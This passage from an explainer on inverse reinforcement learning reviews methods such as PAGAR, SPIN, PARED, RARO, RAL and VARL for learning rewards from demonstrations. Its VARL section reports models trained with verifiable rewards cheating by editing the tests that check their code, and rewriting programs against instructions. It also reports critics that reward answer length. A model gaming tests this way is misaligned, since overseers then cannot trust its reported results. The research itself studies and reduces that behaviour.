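| 0 | 0 to 0.83 | 87% | 0.89 |
| −0.1 | 0 to 1 | 89% | 0.91 |

A looser limit helps because it allows rewards that depend mostly on score, under which following Q would cause a lot of regret. The reward that counts only score enters the set when δ reaches −0.1, because the demonstrator scores 0.1 less than P.

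Zhou and Li's theory suggests the opposite choice, a δ close to its maximum. Their theorems guarantee an acceptable policy if the set contains task-aligned rewards and some available policy has low regret under every reward in the set. They consider it reasonable to assume that the demonstrator's policy meets the second condition, but that doesn't help a learner that can't copy that policy. They also suggest adjusting the size of the set according to the results, which requires a way to judge the results other than the learned reward.

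In two small gridworlds where the agent sees only the area in front of it, PAGAR learned good policies from ten demonstrations, and in some tests from one, and needed less practice than GAIL and a variant of it. It also beat these methods when the demonstrations came from a simpler maze than the ones the learner had to solve. On simulated robots, it reached about the same returns as f-IRL in fewer rounds. When the learner had only recorded data, adding PAGAR to another method, RECOIL, raised the average score in three of four tasks and left it unchanged in the fourth. The largest gain, from 81 to 93 on the half-cheetah, was smaller than the variation between RECOIL's runs. These tests support the claim that a set of rewards transfers better than one, but none tested a learner that lacked an ability the demonstrator had.

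### Aiming for acceptable behaviour

Shah, Agadakos and colleagues (2025), in *Imitation Learning via Focused Satisficing*, reverse the margin by looking for a policy that beats the demonstrator on every feature, rather than a reward that favours the demonstrator. They start from Herbert Simon's idea of satisficing, that people facing hard decisions settle for behaviour that is good enough. For instance, a novice may be happy with a slow, jerky lunar landing as long as the lander doesn't crash.

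Let the features be costs, so that less is better. If fₖ is the learner's total for feature k and f̃ₖ is the demonstration's, the subdominance is

Σₖ max{ 0, αₖ(fₖ − f̃ₖ) + 1 }

Subdominance is zero when the learner beats the demonstration by at least 1/αₖ on every feature. The learner's behaviour then has a lower cost under any non-negative weights, so the demonstrator would find it acceptable. MinSubFI trains the policy to reduce the average subdominance over all demonstrations, without learning a reward first. This objective also has a degenerate solution, in which every αₖ is zero and each term of the subdominance equals 1 whatever the learner does. To avoid it, training starts from a reasonable policy or keeps αₖ above zero.

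In the video game, suppose the costs are 1 minus the score and 1 minus the stars, and both αₖ are 5. P's subdominance is 4.0 and Q's is 7.5, so the learner chooses P. Missing stars add the same kind of penalty as a missing score, and don't outweigh everything else in the objective. But the subdominance can't reach zero, so there is no guarantee that someone who cares about stars would accept P. The choice also depends on the αₖ, and the learner would choose Q if the αₖ for stars were more than eight times the αₖ for score.

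A demonstration influences training only while the learner falls short of beating it by the full margin on at least one feature, so poor demonstrations drop out. The share of demonstrations that still have influence at the solution also gives an estimate of how well the policy generalises. If 15 out of 100 do, the theory predicts that the policy will be acceptable for 85 per cent of new demonstrations on average. This prediction assumes that the learner can achieve the required features, which it cannot do for the star.

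Shah and colleagues tested the method on five simulated tasks, each with 100 demonstrations from a partly trained agent. The acceptance figures below measure how often the learner beat a demonstration on every cost feature, relative to how often one demonstration beat another. The method's results are for the version that practises in the environment.

| Task | Acceptance, cloning | Acceptance, GAIL | Acceptance, MinSubFI | Return, demonstrations | Return, GAIL | Return, MinSubFI |
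|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cart-pole | 0.19 | 2.24 | 2.64 | 116 | 200 | 198 |
| Lunar lander | 0.00 | 0.00 | 1.03 | 113 | 256 | 268 |
| Hopper | 0.00 | 6.40 | 1.63 | 858 | 601 | 1,470 |
| Half-cheetah | 0.00 | 3.99 | 1.93 | 686 | 1,595 | 1,591 |
| Walker | 8.73 | 0.00 | 1.44 | 891 | 489 | 1,688 |

MinSubFI was the only one of the three with an acceptance rate above 1 on every task, though GAIL or cloning did much better on some. Acceptance depends on the chosen cost features and can differ greatly from the true return, as GAIL's result on the hopper shows. T-REX, which learns a reward from ranked demonstrations, had the opposite problem on the cart-pole task. It balanced the pole almost perfectly but moved the cart far more than the demonstrations did, and its acceptance rate was 0.04.

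The researchers also collected lunar landings from inexperienced people using a game controller. These landings had an average return of 173. One version of MinSubFI averaged 193, while the best earlier method, behavioural cloning, averaged −75. The other four versions of MinSubFI ranged from −487 to 6, so success with human data depended heavily on the version.

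## Does the method work for language models?

A language model is a policy. Given a prompt and the text written so far, it assigns a probability to every possible next token, which is a word or part of a word. A demonstration is an answer to the prompt from a person or a stronger model, and the rivals are all the other answers the model could give. The environment is simpler than a road, because the next state is always the old text plus the chosen token. But there are far too many rivals to search. Llama 3 has a vocabulary of 128,000 tokens, so there are about 10⁵¹ possible answers even at a length of ten tokens.

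### Sampled answers as rivals

Zeng, Viano and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Large Language Models with Human Feedback*, write the objective as

maximise over r { minimum over π of E[ r(x, y_E) − r(x, y) + β × KL(π, π_ref) ] }

Here x is the prompt, y_E the demonstrated answer, y an answer from the model π, and π_ref the model before this training began. The KL term replaces the entropy bonus of maximum-entropy IRL. It penalises the rival for moving away from the original model, and β sets the size of the penalty. The inner problem then has an exact solution:

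π(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) × exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x)

Z(x) is a sum over every possible answer, so it has too many terms to compute. An algorithm instead samples answers from the current model and uses those as the rivals.

Samples show what the model usually writes, which may be very different from the answer with the highest reward. Suppose one answer in 10,000 exploits a flaw in the reward. Sixteen samples would include such an answer for only about 0.16 per cent of prompts, so the measured margin would be too large, as it is when a weak solver misses a rival policy.

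Updating the model partly makes up for this. By the formula above, an update raises the exploit's probability from 0.01 to 1.5 per cent if its reward is 5β higher than that of other answers, and to 69 per cent if it is 10β higher. The exploit then appears in the samples, and the next reward update can penalise it. The search for the strongest rival therefore happens over many rounds, and a reward trained only once, against the original model's answers, has barely been tested against strong rivals.

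### Alternating between the reward and the model

Zeng, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *From Demonstrations to Rewards*, turned the objective into a training loop:

1. Train the model to reproduce the demonstrations. This is behavioural cloning, which language-model researchers call supervised fine-tuning (SFT).
2. For each prompt, sample an answer from the current model and pair it with the demonstration.
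3. Train a reward model, a neural network that scores answers, on these pairs with the Bradley–Terry loss. The demonstration always counts as the preferred answer.
4. Update the language model by reinforcement learning to increase its reward, with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model.
5. Return to step 2 with the updated model.

Step 3 uses the Bradley–Terry loss because the raw margin would grow without limit. With this loss, the reward model learns from all the sampled rivals, not just the strongest.

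In the first experiment, a model with 1 billion parameters learned to summarise Reddit posts from 10,000 summaries by a model with 6.9 billion. A GPT-4 judge preferred the small model's summaries to the large one's 24 per cent of the time after supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and 33 per cent after the full method. The large model's developers had trained it on human preference comparisons, so the demonstrations already reflected human preferences.

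For dialogue, Zeng and colleagues used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model and UltraChat, a dataset of demonstrated conversations. They tested the learned reward on RewardBench, which measures how often a reward model scores the better of two answers higher. Guessing would score 50 per cent. SPIN is an earlier method that also learns from demonstrations alone.

| Source of the reward | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning | Average |
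|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT model's log probabilities | 37.3 | 50.1 | 62.2 | 74.1 | 55.9 |
| SPIN, round 1 | 31.0 | 55.7 | 61.7 | 26.8 | 43.8 |
| SPIN, round 2 | 22.4 | 52.1 | 52.0 | 29.1 | 38.9 |
| Learned reward, round 1 | 83.4 | 58.6 | 50.2 | 81.7 | 68.5 |
| Learned reward, round 2 | 79.6 | 62.7 | 48.9 | 87.9 | 69.8 |

The learned reward is much better on chat and reasoning, but on safety it is no better than guessing. A likely reason is that ordinary conversations include few refusals of harmful requests, so the demonstrations give little evidence about them.

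The language model improved less than the reward did. Its average score on the six tests of the Open LLM Leaderboard rose from 60.0 to 62.8 per cent over two rounds. Nearly two thirds of that gain came from TruthfulQA, which tests whether a model repeats common falsehoods. The model's score on MMLU, a broad test of knowledge, fell from 59.7 to 58.1. Its score on MT-Bench, a set of 80 multi-turn questions marked out of 10, rose from 5.37 to 6.60.

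### How SPIN drops the reward model

Chen, Deng and colleagues introduced SPIN (self-play fine-tuning) in 2024. It uses the same pairs but needs no separate reward model. Rearranging the formula for the best policy gives

r(x, y) = β log[ π(y|x) / π_ref(y|x) ] + β log Z(x)

The last term is the same for every answer to a prompt, so it cancels when we subtract one answer's reward from another's. SPIN puts the remaining log ratios into the Bradley–Terry loss, with the previous round's model as π_ref, and trains the language model directly. If the new model doubles the probability of the demonstration and halves the probability of the previous model's answer, the implied preference margin is β log 4, or about 1.39β.

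This saves memory and removes the reinforcement learning stage, but it also removes the requirement that the model be optimal for some reward. The loss depends only on the ratio between the demonstration's probability and that of the model's own answer. Zeng and colleagues (2026) illustrate the danger with direct preference optimisation (DPO), which applies the same substitution to human comparisons. Suppose a model gives two answers a probability of one half each, and people preferred the first. The loss reaches its minimum as soon as the second answer's probability is zero, even if most of the probability has moved to a third answer that no data support. SPIN's loss does not prevent such an error either, but SPIN samples again in each round, so a later round can correct it.

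In the 2025 experiments, SPIN's MT-Bench score rose to 6.16 after one round and then collapsed to 3.29. Its accuracy on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, fell from 39.9 per cent before training to 24.8 per cent after the second round. Zeng and colleagues ran SPIN themselves as a baseline, so better tuning might have prevented the collapse.

### Learning from demonstrations and preferences together

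Once demonstrations train a reward model, human comparisons can train the same one. Alignment with Integrated Human Feedback (AIHF), a 2024 method by Li and colleagues, maximises

γ × log likelihood of the demonstrations + α × log likelihood of the comparisons

Setting γ to zero gives the usual procedure of training a reward on comparisons and then optimising the model against it. The 2026 article by Zeng and colleagues reports an average of 72.6 per cent on RewardBench for AIHF, compared with 71.2 for a reward trained on comparisons alone. The gain came from reasoning, where the score rose from 69.2 to 76.8 per cent. Safety rose by only 0.3 points and the scores for chat and hard chat fell slightly, so the demonstrations did little for safety and hard chat, the two categories where the reward trained on comparisons alone was weakest.

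### A critic that recognises the author

A reward model trained to tell demonstrations from a model's answers, often called a critic, can learn who wrote an answer instead of how good it is. Suppose human writers use contractions such as "don't" in 90 per cent of answers and the model uses them in 10 per cent. The humans are right 80 per cent of the time and the model 60 per cent. A critic can identify the author 90 per cent of the time from contractions alone, but only 60 per cent of the time from correctness alone. If the two features are independent, the best critic gives a wrong answer with contractions an 82 per cent chance of being human and a right answer without them only 13 per cent, so training against it teaches the model to use contractions.

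The critic can become useful later, but only if its training continues past the first round. Once the model uses contractions as often as people do, they no longer help distinguish its answers from human ones, and a retrained critic has to rely on correctness. It then gives right answers a 57 per cent chance of being human and wrong answers a 33 per cent chance.

In *Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans*, Wiliński, Liu and Nagpal (2026) trained such a critic against an SFT model's answers, froze it, and optimised the model. Their method, PARED, bases the reward on eight features of an answer, including its length. The average answer grew from 574 to 1,480 tokens, although the demonstrations averaged 532. By the end, a random answer from the model outscored a random demonstration about 92 per cent of the time.

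The original samples did not include very long answers, so the critic had not been trained against them. When the researchers kept retraining the critic on recent answers, the average length stayed near 650 tokens. The model trained with this updated critic beat the original model in 85.8 per cent of comparisons, excluding ties, compared with 58.1 per cent for the model trained with a frozen critic.

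Length was also a problem in *Right in the Right Way* (Damani, Puri and colleagues, 2026), which shows that continuously retraining the critic is not always enough. When the critic was given whole stories, it relied heavily on their length, and the length of the model's stories swung up and down during training.

### Changing the labels

One fix is to train the critic only on answers written by language models. Sun and van der Schaar's Inverse-RLignment (2024) trains its critic to tell an SFT model's answers from those of the same model before SFT, so the critic cannot simply detect human writing. But SFT also changes a model's style, and the critic may still detect that. According to Wiliński and colleagues, the paper's experiments used a fixed critic to choose among several sampled answers and did not retrain it against an improving model.

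*Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar, 2025) presents R-AIRL, a method that scores the individual tokens of a written chain of reasoning. Its positive examples are the demonstrations and any reasoning by the model that reaches the same final answer. Its negative examples are demonstrations with errors inserted and the model's other attempts.

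The contractions example shows why both changes matter. Suppose half of the model's answers agree with the demonstrations. If those answers are added to the positive examples, 63 per cent of the positives contain contractions but only 10 per cent of the negatives do, so contractions still distinguish the two groups. If a corrupted copy of every demonstration is also added to the negatives, the share is 63 per cent in both groups, and contractions no longer distinguish them.

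Fanconi and colleagues tested three models with 4 to 8 billion parameters on school mathematics (GSM8K), general science (MMLU-Pro) and medical questions (MedReason). They tried three versions of the reward, applied to the final token only, every fifteenth token or every token. The best version beat SFT in seven of nine combinations of model and dataset. On GSM8K the gains were 14 to 16 points, for example from 70.1 to 85.8 per cent for Qwen2.5-7B. The other four gains were between 1.7 and 2.5 points, about the size of the uncertainty in each score. Choosing the best version after seeing the scores also favours the method.

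Denser rewards were worse for training the models. The final-token reward was best in seven cases, while rewarding every token cut Qwen2.5-7B's GSM8K score to 38.4 per cent. Denser rewards were more useful for finding mistakes. The researchers inserted one error into a correct solution and checked where the reward dropped most. With Llama 3.1 8B and a reward on every token, the largest drop was within one token of the error 66 per cent of the time, against 12 per cent by chance.

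The reward also helped to choose among sampled solutions. Picking the highest-scoring of sixteen solutions beat picking one at random in 26 of 27 settings. The largest gain was 17 points, for the failed GSM8K model, but that raised it only to 55.7 per cent, well below SFT.

R-AIRL's labels depend on comparing final answers. On a mathematics problem, checking that two numbers match is almost the same as checking the solution, so the method comes close to using an automatic verifier. The same rule would be hard to apply to a poem or an essay, where two good answers may have nothing in common.

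### Limiting what the critic can see

PARED takes the opposite approach and restricts the critic's inputs to eight features of each answer. Another language model scores the answer for helpfulness and harmlessness, and the other features are the answer's length and how much of it concerns each of several topics. The critic is a logistic regression on these features, their squares and their pairwise products, 44 terms in all, so Wiliński and colleagues could read its coefficients and see that it rewarded length.

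They trained Qwen2.5-3B on 4,000 demonstrations by GPT-5.1, half for adults and half for children. Each audience had its own critic, but both shared one language model. The table shows how often a Gemini judge preferred each trained model to the original, excluding ties.

| Training | Adults | Children | Both |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | 71.9% | 85.8% | 79.0% |
| SFT, then DPO | 75.9% | 87.9% | 82.0% |
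| SFT, then maximising helpfulness and harmlessness | 68.6% | 79.0% | 73.8% |
| SFT, then PARED | 80.1% | 91.5% | 85.8% |

The method in the third row uses two of PARED's features but does not account for how much of each the demonstrations contain. Its low score suggests that the critic learned more from the demonstrations than to reward higher values of those features. On Gemma 3 4B, however, simply maximising the two scores won 75.9 per cent of comparisons, while PARED after SFT won 61.8 per cent.

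PARED also did worse than SFT when it started from the original model with 4,000 demonstrations, with a win rate of 72.1 per cent compared with 79.0 per cent for SFT. With only 500 demonstrations, PARED did better, with 64.6 per cent compared with 57.9 per cent. All these comparisons used the same AI judge, so the results may partly reflect its bias towards certain styles.

A small set of features protects against shortcuts outside the set, but the designer has to think of everything that matters. If correctness is not among the features and does not affect them, the critic cannot reward it. Mixed labels and corrupted demonstrations let the critic find unexpected signs of quality, but mixed labels require a way to tell which answers agree, and corrupted demonstrations require a way to damage a good answer. When answers can be checked, I would start with the labels. For style or tone, which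 can't be checked, a few readable features seem safer, provided the critic keeps learning.

Damani and colleagues' solution lies between the two. Before the critic sees a story, another language model summarises its plot, style and tone. This removed the large swings in length and raised the story judge's scores. The summary can include qualities that are hard to express as a number, but you can't inspect its coefficients as you can with PARED.

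### Comparing answers side by side

*Escaping the Verifier* (Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov, 2025) describes RARO, a method in which one language model both answers questions and acts as the critic, reasoning in writing in both roles. The critic sees a demonstration and the model's answer to the same question, and has to pick out the demonstration. The critic gets a reward of 1 if it chooses correctly, and the answering role gets 1 if the critic chooses wrongly.

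The critic can also declare a tie, for a smaller reward. In the best setting on mathematics, the critic received 0.55 for a tie, so naming an answer gave it a higher expected reward only when it had more than a 55 per cent chance of being right. When the two answers are equally good, a guess by the critic would give the model a reward of 0 or 1 at random, while a tie always gives it 0.6.

Cai and colleagues tested RARO on poetry, on the DeepMath collection of mathematics problems, and on Countdown, a puzzle whose solution is an arithmetic expression equal to 24. In the table, logit-based training rewards reasoning that makes the demonstrated answer more probable, and RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) rewards answers that pass an automatic check of correctness. The poetry score is how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the demonstrated one.

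| Training | Countdown, 1.5B model | DeepMath, 7B model | Poetry, 7B model |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 2.0% | 44.2% | 1.2% |
| SFT | 40.7% | 42.3% | 5.9% |
| Three rounds of DPO | 40.4% | 36.9% | 5.1% |
| Logit-based | 2.2% | 49.3% | 3.9% |
| RARO | 54.4% | 57.5% | 25.0% |
| RLVR | 57.7% | 66.2% | – |

RARO beat every method that had no access to a verifier. It nearly matched RLVR on the puzzle, where checking an answer is much easier than finding one. It was almost nine points behind RLVR on mathematics, where a critic may have to solve the problem to check an answer.

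Removing any part of the method lowered the 1.5B model's DeepMath score from 41.3 per cent. The score fell to 38.6 without the tie, 36.9 without the side-by-side comparison, and 35.4 without stored examples of past answers. Without those examples, the critic could no longer detect old tricks, and the model cycled through a fixed set of them. On poetry, the rewards of both the critic and the model still oscillated during training.

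The critic remained useful after training. Using it to choose among sixteen answers from the 1.5B model in a knockout tournament raised accuracy from 41.3 to 53.6 per cent. All sixteen answers came from the same model, so the critic must have learned something about quality. This is encouraging because a critic of this kind would have no differences left to detect if the model matched the demonstrator perfectly.

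### Can a larger judge replace the verifier?

*Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) uses a simpler game with a larger critic. Its method, Reinforced Adversarial Learning (RAL), trains a separate language model as a judge. The judge is given one final answer at a time, without the reasoning, and estimates the probability that it is a reference answer. That estimate is the only reward for the model learning to reason. To keep the judge from improving much faster than the model, training skips the judge's updates when its recent accuracy is too high.

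The models all came from the Qwen3 family. On multiplying four-digit numbers, RAL matched training with a verifier when the judge had 1.7 or 4 billion parameters. Countdown-Code, a harder test, is a version of the number puzzle in which the model edits a short program. There, with a judge of 32 billion parameters, RAL overtook both verifier-based baselines after 4,000 training steps. SFT reached about 45 per cent. The researchers trained RAL for longer than the baselines, so these results show that a judge can replace the verifier, but not with the same amount of training.

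Damani and colleagues had less success training models with a critic alone. On bug fixing and Countdown-Code, the critic's reward kept answers close to the demonstrations but barely improved accuracy. Their critic started as a copy of the model it was judging, whereas Bou and colleagues varied the judge's size independently and found that larger judges and longer training both helped. This fits the contraction example, in which correctness becomes the best remaining clue only after the model has matched the style, and only if the critic can recognise correct answers. Numbers and short expressions also leave little room for style, which makes these tasks unusually favourable.

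RAL's most open-ended task was writing abstracts for grant applications to the US National Institutes of Health from their titles. Human scientists and a group of AI judges found its abstracts harder to tell from real ones than leading language models' abstracts were. This is good evidence that RAL's abstracts resemble real ones, but an abstract can look authentic without describing sound research.

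### Combining demonstrations with a verifier

If a verifier exists, demonstrations can supply what it doesn't measure. Damani and colleagues' method, VARL, multiplies the two signals:

reward = (1 if the answer passes the check, otherwise 0) × critic's probability that the answer is a demonstration

A wrong answer therefore gets no reward, however human it looks. Among correct answers, the critic penalises whatever the model does more often than people do. For example, a model trained only on a story judge's preferences gave more than half of its stories an ominous tone, compared with about 10 per cent of human stories. If tone were the critic's only feature and the model's share were exactly half, an ominous story would have a probability of 0.1/(0.1 + 0.5) = 0.17 of being human-written, and any other story 0.9/(0.9 + 0.5) = 0.64. Writing fewer ominous stories would increase the model's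 reward until the shares matched.

They tested VARL in three settings:

- On fixing bugs in Python programs, it raised Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy from 50 to 65 per cent, about as high as RLVR. RLVR tended to rewrite whole programs, despite instructions not to, while VARL made small edits like those of human programmers.
- On stories, it raised Llama 3.1 8B's win rate against human writers from 2 to 22 per cent. RLVR scored slightly higher, but its stories were less varied and less like human ones.
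- On Countdown-Code, where a model can cheat by editing the test that checks its program, VARL raised Qwen2.5-3B's true accuracy from 20 to 60 per cent and cheated in about 1 per cent of cases. RLVR cheated in more than 96 per cent, even with a penalty for moving away from the SFT model.

The last result is striking because 10 per cent of the demonstrations also contained cheating. VARL's cheating rate rose briefly around step 30 but fell as the critic learned that edited tests usually came from the model. This protection against cheating depends on honest behaviour being common in the demonstrations. If most of them had contained edited tests, the critic would have rewarded editing the tests.

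### Reconstructing what a finished model was trained to value

Maximum-margin IRL can also use a trained model as the demonstrator. In *Insights from the Inverse* (2024), Joselowitz and colleagues applied it to models trained on human feedback. According to Wiliński and colleagues, Joselowitz's team trained a network to turn a language model's internal activations into a reward score, then tested this reward by fine-tuning models with it.

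Reconstructing the reward from SPIN's log ratio, which compares a model's probabilities before and after training, takes less computation but can be inaccurate. Zeng and colleagues (2026) report that a reward read from a DPO-trained model in this way averaged 51.2 per cent on RewardBench, close to guessing, while a separate reward model trained on the same human comparisons averaged 71.2 per cent. The ratio also leaves out the prompt-dependent term β log Z(x), so it can only compare answers to the same prompt.

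Even an accurate reconstruction of the reward may not reveal the purpose of the training. Suppose developers train a model to be polite, and its answers also become shorter. Politeness rises from 0.5 to 0.9 and brevity from 0.1 to 0.9. If the original model is the only policy used for comparison, the maximum-margin weights are proportional to the difference, (0.4, 0.8), so brevity gets twice the weight of politeness. If the preferred answers in a test set are usually both polite and short, this reward will predict people's choices well. Fine-tuning a new model with it might also reproduce the trained model's behaviour. To tell whether the training was meant to reward politeness or brevity, a researcher would need answers that are polite but long, or short but rude.
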